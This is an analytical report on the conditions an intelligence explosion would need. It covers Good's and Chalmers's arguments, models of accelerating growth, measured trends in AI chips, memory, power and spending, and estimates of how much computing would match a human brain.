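# Preconditions for an intelligence explosion: computing growth, models of human cognition and timing

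## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the conditions it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can do artificial intelligence (AI) research build better machines, which then do the research even better. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

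Good leaves much of this argument unstated. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good describes a single step, from the first machine to a better one, whereas an explosion needs the step to repeat, with each machine building a successor that is better at building successors. Good also assumes that designers improve faster than the design problem gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to his word "unquestionably" for this reason. Diminishing returns, or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop, could prevent an explosion even after machines could do all of the research. Good also doesn't say how long a round of design takes, so his argument fits an explosion lasting a month or several centuries.

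Good wrote in the paper's abstract that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to a sentence quoted in organism.earth's collection of his writing. He also expected it to be "ultraparallel", performing very many operations at once, even though computer circuits would probably pulse about a million times faster than the brain's.

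Later writers turned these remarks into a fuller argument with two premises. The first is that science will produce an account of human cognition detailed enough to write as software. The second is that computing speed, capacity and networking will keep growing exponentially. The conclusion is that computers will at some point run that software well enough to do research, and the machine researchers will improve their successors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came close to this argument in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He proposed that engineers probe the brain's circuits and copy a design that evolution has already proven, and added that in some fields the algorithms already exist and need only faster computers. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves attacked the first premise, arguing that the brain gets harder to understand the more deeply scientists study it.

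### The conditions

For the conclusion to follow, six things have to hold.

1. Computers must be powerful enough to run a program that does research as well as a person, at a price somebody will pay.
2. Somebody must find a way to reproduce human research ability in a machine. A theory of cognition is one candidate, but any method that works will do.
3. Copying the machine researcher must be cheap, so that one can become thousands.
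4. Each improvement must add more to research ability than the growing difficulty of the next one takes away.
5. No necessary input may run short, whether chips for experiments, training data, electricity, or people for the work that machines cannot yet do.
6. Rounds of improvement must be short enough for the acceleration to matter.

Any intelligence explosion needs adequate hardware, machines that can do research, improvements that outpace the rising difficulty of making more, and inputs that don't run out. Easy copying and short improvement cycles mostly affect how fast it happens rather than whether it happens, though this distinction needs some qualification.

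An intelligence explosion needs enough hardware, but that hardware may not have to keep growing. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. If they are right, exponential growth in computing affects when an explosion could begin and perhaps how far it goes, but not every explosion requires it.

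Good's machine is better than any human designer, so a single copy might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. A machine that merely equals a good human researcher adds one researcher to the world, so it would be important only if it ran in large numbers or at high speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes an argument of this second kind, based on quantity. Global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while total AI cognitive labour, on the paper's figures, is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour. This difference has little effect on overall growth as long as AI does a tiny share of the work. Once AI labour rivals human labour in size, the combined total grows much faster, and the paper estimates that this would be enough to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

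General competence at a human level would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) name one absolute prerequisite, an AI that can understand and improve its own design. If an AI were only clever enough to be a household servant, progress would still be limited by the depth and speed of human thought. They would consider a rise from human level to a thousand times human level "an explosion of sorts" even if it took a century.

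### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's paragraph as a chain of premises that a critic can deny one at a time. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, to mean one at least as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers claims that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

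The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction yields human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation alone is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

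For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 rounds. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, as in Chalmers's own example, the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent, so there is no intelligence explosion.

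Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because, even among humans, modest differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what gets designed. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This example is weak support because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, so it is little evidence of how much extra ability helps once the easier discoveries have been made. Recent work replaces the analogy with a measurable quantity, the returns ratio, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

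Proportionality does not determine the speed either. Forty-nine rounds take about four years at a month each, and nearly five centuries at ten years each. Chalmers justifies "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Faster hardware might produce runaway growth by itself, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion and traces to a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, because machines could get faster without getting smarter or the reverse, though each would contribute to the other. Writing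 in 2010, Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck to AI was software rather than hardware, and he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate hardware trends.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument can instead use any capacity that helps to increase itself, such as programming ability, along with another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. This version needs the extra assumption that the two rise together, since machines might become superb at programming without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which the wider economy can use.

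Chalmers added that the process could start below human level, because a much less intelligent system that could improve itself would set off the same sequence, although he knew of no clear practical case. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, since people or the machines themselves may decline to build the next system. The six conditions exclude this obstacle and concern what would happen if developers continued.

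### Compute and efficiency

Much of the evidence on these conditions is expressed in units of computing work. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many of these steps a machine performs each second. "Compute" is the usual word for both the work and the capacity to do it.

Developers use compute to train a model (training compute), to run it (inference compute), and to test research ideas, for instance by training small models with competing designs (experimental compute). The distinction matters because a company might own enough chips to run a hundred thousand machine researchers but have too few left over to test their ideas.

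Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that gets the same result with half the compute is twice as efficient. As a simple measure, they use the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They acknowledge that this measure is narrow because it leaves out what models can do with their training and how the gains vary with model size.

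Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with three times the chips and four times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. Ord similarly calculates total AI labour as the compute devoted to research times the efficiency of the AI systems, so a better algorithm has the same effect as adding workers. He warns that such a model strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. It could understate what happens if the systems also become smarter.

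### Kinds of growth, and what counts as an explosion

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while in super-exponential growth the rate keeps rising. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. In the table, each kind of growth starts at 1 and first doubles after two years.

| Year | Exponential: one doubling every two years | Super-exponential: one doubling in the first two years, two in the next two, then three, then four | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
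|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | – |
| 8 | 16 | 1,024 | – |

The singular column shows the speed explosion described above, smoothed into a curve. For most of the first three years, it would be hard to distinguish from the other two columns.

Economists often model such processes with the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its rate of change, and k and p are constants. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1, exponential when p equals 1, and singular when p is above 1 (the last column has p = 2 and k = ¼). No value of p produces the growth in the middle column. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, yet A is finite at every date. He argues that the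 middle case becomes the normal one once a model allows for improvements arriving in separate rounds, because singular growth then requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero.

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how it is measured. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Ord discusses a real example from chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every finite level by some date, is less sensitive to the choice of measure, because the quantity's logarithm also passes every finite level by that date.

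Writers also disagree about what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, requires only a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Ord does not require infinity either, and doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to reach it. He thinks models that reach infinity in finite time may fit for a while and then fail, as exponential models do when a population outgrows its food.

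From here on, this report uses the looser definition, which is more practical. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI systems do more and better AI research. Progress speeds up when the percentage growth rate of a stated measure, such as algorithmic efficiency, rises. The process need not reach infinity and may end at a ceiling. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter term, which requires the growth rate to keep rising while outside inputs, such as human researchers and hardware, stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

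In this usage, a large, one-off gain in speed is not an explosion, though it could matter as much as one. Ord observes that if AI systems made research ten times faster but never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace, and the shape of the curve would not change.

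## How fast computing speed, capacity and networking grow

The first condition for an intelligence explosion is enough computing power to run a machine researcher at a price somebody will pay. The usual reason for expecting this is "exponential growth in computing", but the phrase runs together several quantities that grow at very different rates:

- the speed of a single chain of operations, in which each step needs the result of the one before
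- throughput, the total number of operations a chip performs each second when it works on many at once
- memory, meaning both how much data a chip can hold and how fast it can fetch that data (its bandwidth)
- the installed stock of chips in the world
- the links between chips, which have a bandwidth of their own and also a delay, the time even the shortest message takes to arrive

A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln g years. At 2.5 times a year, it doubles every nine months, and at 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies a quantity by about 9,500 and the second by 54.

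### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years, which is the usual form of Moore's law. The law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed.

For decades, smaller transistors were faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches faster, while each square millimetre of chip uses the same power. This scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current when their voltage gets too low, so manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. Raising the clock speed (the number of cycles a chip completes each second) then produced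 more heat than a cooling system could remove.

Intel's fastest processor went from 100 million cycles a second in 1994 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 38-fold increase. Its fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 billion, less than double the 2004 figure. Sequential computation has sped up somewhat more because designers found ways to do more in each cycle, but its growth has remained slower than it was between 1994 and 2004.

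Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put more processors side by side. The graphics processing unit (GPU) took this furthest, since it was designed to compute many pixels at once. GPUs also suit neural networks, because most of a network's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the individual multiplications don't depend on one another. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace how Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, adapted GPUs to this work. Nvidia added hardware for short, 16-bit numbers in 2016. In 2017 it added "tensor cores", each of which could do 64 multiplications and additions per cycle.

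Adding processors only partly substitutes for making each one faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed a rule in 1967 that if a fraction s of a task has to run in sequence, adding processors can make the whole task at most 1/s times faster. A program that is 5 percent sequential can therefore run at most 20 times faster. This limit weakens the case for a speed explosion, which depends on machine designers that think faster with every doubling. Since the mid-2000s, doublings of throughput have been better suited to running more designers than to running each one faster.

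### Measured growth rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit throughput of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. This is growth of about 62 percent a year, faster than Moore's law. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates only 36 percent a year. Most of the gap seems to come from what each study counts. Rahman treats tensor cores and special number formats as improvements on top of the 36 percent, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores in their figure. They also restrict their sample to data-centre chips, because they think lower estimates give too much weight to hardware that few people use.

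They also reject "Huang's law", a figure named after Nvidia's chief executive that implies nearly twice the progress they find. It mixes results for 16-bit numbers with results for numbers as short as 4 bits. A chip can process shorter numbers faster, but they think it implausible that developers can keep shortening them.

Memory has improved much more slowly. Its size and bandwidth on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs double every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over ten years at these rates, a chip's arithmetic gets about 127 times faster, but its access to data gets only 8 times faster. A growing share of the arithmetic capacity then sits idle unless programmers have the chip do more work on each piece of data it fetches.

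The stock of chips has grown faster than the performance of individual chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It converts them into equivalents of the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. On this measure, computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter. The two rates match only once sales have grown steadily for some time.

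In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when the H100's arrival coincided with the demand that followed ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A longer Epoch AI series shows the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The 3.3 figure therefore looks inflated by one exceptional year, and 2.5 is the better guide to current growth.

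Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents. It later estimated that 20.2 million had been sold by the end of 2025. In the same later analysis, the capacity of the largest single data centre rose from about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The fitted growth rate is 3.3 times a year, but it is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied those points at random within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

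Up to early 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while their cost and power needs both doubled every year. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5× per year. The largest training run Epoch AI has documented is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

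| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput of an Nvidia data-centre GPU | to 2025 | 1.62× | 1.43 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory size and bandwidth of the same GPUs | to 2025 | 1.23× | 3.3–3.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
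| Capacity of the largest data centre | 2024–2026 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. Developers can keep this up for a while by training for longer or using a larger share of the world's chips. After that, training compute can grow no faster than the supply of computing capacity.

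### Better chips and more spending

The computing capacity sold in a year equals spending on chips multiplied by performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip and weights each by its share of spending. It uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

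Epoch AI's quarterly data make it possible to separate the two factors. In 2025 dollars, spending on these chips was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

- From 2023 to 2024, spending rose 3.1 times and performance per dollar 1.23 times, so the capacity sold rose 3.1 × 1.23 = 3.8 times.
- From 2024 to 2025, spending rose 1.63 times and performance per dollar 1.91 times, so the capacity sold rose 1.63 × 1.91 = 3.1 times.

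Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in the first year. Better chips contributed more in the second, as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia GPUs. Over the two years, extra spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

If spending levelled off while chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, the capacity sold each year would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months, and a tenfold rise would take almost six years instead of two and a half. Growth in the total stock would slow more gently, because even constant sales would add a lot to what is already installed. If sales had been growing by 2.5 times a year and nobody scrapped old chips, the stock would grow by about 1.9 times in the first year after spending levelled off and 1.7 times in the second, before slowing gradually towards 1.49 times a year.

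The 49 percent may not last. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, so three years of data cover little more than one change of chip generation. Part of the improvement also comes from how Epoch AI values chips. It values those that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what they cost to make, but Nvidia's at their sale price, which includes a large profit. A shift towards in-house chips therefore raises measured performance per dollar even if the technology does not improve.

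### Delays between chips

Developers train a large model in steps. In each step, they split a batch of text among many chips, and each chip calculates how its share of the text should change the model. The chips then combine their results before the next step begins. Within the model, each layer also needs the output of the layer before it. Developers can shorten the arithmetic in a step by spreading it over more chips, but the chips still have to exchange messages, and adding chips doesn't reduce the delay in sending them.

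In a hypothetical three-month training run (7.8 million seconds) for a model with 200 layers, a million steps would allow 7.8 seconds per step, so delays of a few microseconds would hardly matter. But larger models need more text, and past a certain batch size, putting more text into each step adds little, so developers have to take more steps. With a billion steps, each could last only 7.8 milliseconds. In that time the computation has to pass through all 200 layers and back again, which leaves about 20 microseconds per layer in each direction for arithmetic and messages together. A message between chips takes microseconds however many chips there are, so adding chips soon stops helping.

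In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph found that in a three-month training run, moving data starts to leave chips idle for much of the time above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. Above roughly 10³¹ FLOP, such a run becomes infeasible even for a developer who tolerates idle chips. The first threshold is about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the second is about 20,000 times. If training compute grows fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the first threshold in about two years and the second in about six. Both thresholds depend on assumptions about hardware and training methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that much larger runs could be possible if training works with larger batches or with models that have fewer, wider layers.

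Bandwidth between chips has grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. According to Nvidia's specifications, the direct links of its data-centre GPUs went from 160 gigabytes a second on the P100 of 2016 to 1,800 on the B200 of 2024. This elevenfold rise amounts to about 35 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Peak 16-bit throughput rose about a hundredfold between the same two chips.

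Distance sets a minimum delay on communication between computers. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so a message between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least five milliseconds each way. Communicating less often reduces the effect of this delay. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight groups of chips, which worked separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The models did as well as ones trained with constant communication, with about 500 times less communication. This helps with slow connections between sites, but each group must still take its steps in order. Epoch AI says that training across several campuses is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

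These limits apply to a single training run. Once a machine researcher has been trained, thousands of copies can work on separate problems while exchanging very little data. Slow networking therefore restricts the size of the model developers can train much more than the number of copies they can run.

### The law of accelerating returns and the S-curve

The rates so far each cover two decades or less, but Kurzweil claims a much longer trend. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy through the twentieth century and found exponential growth whose rate was itself rising. He saw integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth technology in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each earlier technology had slowed as it approached its limits, and a new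 one had taken over. He expected a sixth to replace flat integrated circuits and suggested three-dimensional ones.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential. The standard S-curve is the logistic function, y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the time when y reaches half the ceiling. Its growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so y still grows at 99 percent of its initial rate when it is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and at 90 percent when it is at 10 percent. With noisy data, nobody can distinguish such a curve from an exponential until much of the growth is over.

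Modis is right that a good exponential fit is no evidence against a ceiling. But the fit also doesn't show how high the ceiling is, so his objection can't be used to predict whether growth will start to slow in two doublings or in twenty. Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. He and Modis disagree about whether another technology will always be ready to take over when one slows.

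Clock speeds followed an S-curve and flattened, and parallel chips such as GPUs then took over, much as Kurzweil would have predicted. But GPUs help only with work that divides into parallel parts, whereas faster clocks sped up nearly every program. Del Sozzo and colleagues also point out that gains in GPUs have generally required more energy and higher prices, unlike gains in ordinary processors during the late twentieth century. Nvidia's top GPU of 2025 used two to three times as much power as the best server processors and cost almost five times as much.

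There is little sign in current data that the growth rate keeps rising. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The newer estimate of 1.7 years is weak evidence of acceleration because it counts chips' faster arithmetic on low-precision numbers, weights chips by sales, and has a confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth in capacity sold has fallen by more than half since 2023.

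### Power, memory and capital

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030, without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. Technical feasibility does not guarantee that anyone will pay for this growth. Experts disagree about what happens after 2030.

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the power needs of the largest supercomputer kept doubling every year, they would grow from 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 9.6 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors, at one site. Companies can ease the problem by building at several sites, though this brings the delays described above. More efficient chips also help. Del Sozzo and colleagues find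 that performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar, which suggests that money may be the tighter limit over time, even if grid connections hold up particular projects.

Memory is now the most visible shortage. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's output in 2025 and that prices jumped early in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. AI companies can no longer get much more of it by outbidding other buyers, so further growth has to come from new factories or better memory. The shortage most affects the use of trained models, because fetching data often limits them more than arithmetic does.

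Capital may be the firmest limit of the three. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that faster growth would require dramatic economic changes.

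Even keeping up the present pace would be hard. If spending of $1 trillion a year grew 1.63-fold each year, as spending on chips did in 2025, it would reach about $11.5 trillion after five years, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output. An economy that AI had already enlarged might afford this. Otherwise, spending growth has to slow within several years, and growth in compute would then fall back towards the rate at which chips improve.

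### Whether the growth has to continue

The first condition is that computers have enough compute to run a machine researcher. The growth rate affects only how soon they reach that level, so its importance depends on how far away the level is. The table shows how long the world's stock of AI compute would take to grow by a given factor, assuming that sales have grown 2.5-fold a year until now and that nobody scraps old chips.

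| Increase needed | Sales keep growing 2.5× a year | Spending levels off, chips improve 49% a year | Sales level off completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 30× | 4 years | 7 years | 48 years |
| 1,000× | 8 years | 16 years | about 1,700 years |

If existing computers are within a factor of three of the computing power needed for an intelligence explosion, the end of exponential growth would delay it by a year or two. If they fall short by a factor of a thousand, some kind of exponential growth is necessary, although better chips alone could provide it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed, so hardware need not make up the whole shortfall.

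In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon explicitly avoid assuming that Moore's law will continue, or that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped. They treat more hardware as one of several things that could speed up the arrival of AI, along with better algorithms and larger datasets. Their argument can still hold if hardware progress slows for a long time, but they can say less about timing as a result.

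Eth and Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion implies that once machines were doing the research, the explosion could continue without further growth in compute, but this is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues caution that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more compute, and that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply. If researchers kept finding better algorithms partly because they had more chips to test them on, a fixed number of chips would slow the research.

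## How much computing would match a human brain

Existing computers may be fast enough for a machine researcher or a thousand times too slow, depending on how much computing the job takes. Most estimates start from the human brain because it is the one system known to do research at a human level. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The computer would only have to match the brain's inputs and outputs. His answer is an amount that would be enough, but the minimum may be well below it, since a better design might need less computing.

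### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that engineers can partly reproduce in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it as a yardstick. Moravec (1998) reasoned in three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
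3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step assumes that the whole brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10¹³. He found some support for the later, size-based figure in chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency.

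The estimate in the second step may be too low. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve fibre, whereas Carlsmith describes neural networks that need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the firing of a single cell, in some cases a retinal cell. But the designers of those networks were aiming for accuracy rather than efficiency. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, and he trusts the whole approach less than a direct count of the brain's signals.

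### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires too.

In the simplest model, a computer handles a spike at a synapse by adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. The computing needed is the number of synapses, times the spikes each receives per second, times the FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, partly because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over time. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

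Earlier estimates were often higher because they assumed faster firing. Carlsmith quotes a 1999 calculation by Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If each calculation corresponds to a spike, 200 is far too many. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain does. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹⁴. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave an upper figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per signal for complex processing in the neuron's branches.

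Carlsmith then checks whether other processes would raise the total:

- **Deciding when to fire.** There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second. Simple models need about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane, needs about 10⁶ per neuron, or 10¹⁷.
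- **Learning.** Synapses change strength with experience. The standard training method in machine learning roughly doubles the cost of running a network, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike at a synapse.
- **Other signals.** Hormone-like chemicals and non-neuronal cells also affect thought, but they mostly act more slowly or less precisely, so he expects them to add little.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements, and he acknowledges that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates. The count also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, before multiplying by the FLOPs in each update.

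### Limits from energy and communication

Physics limits how much information the brain can process with the energy it has. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, uses a smaller minimum energy and gets a limit of 1.6 × 10²².

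Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that real synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, close to the range from counting spikes. The agreement is only suggestive, because erasing a bit and performing a FLOP are different operations. A program might also need many FLOPs to imitate a physical process that uses almost no energy in the brain. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the energy limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

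Computers also have to move data, which for many large problems is harder than the arithmetic. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures this ability as the number of links in a large random network that a computer can follow each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats a spike passing through a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The Sequoia supercomputer held the record at the time with 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, near the bottom of this range.

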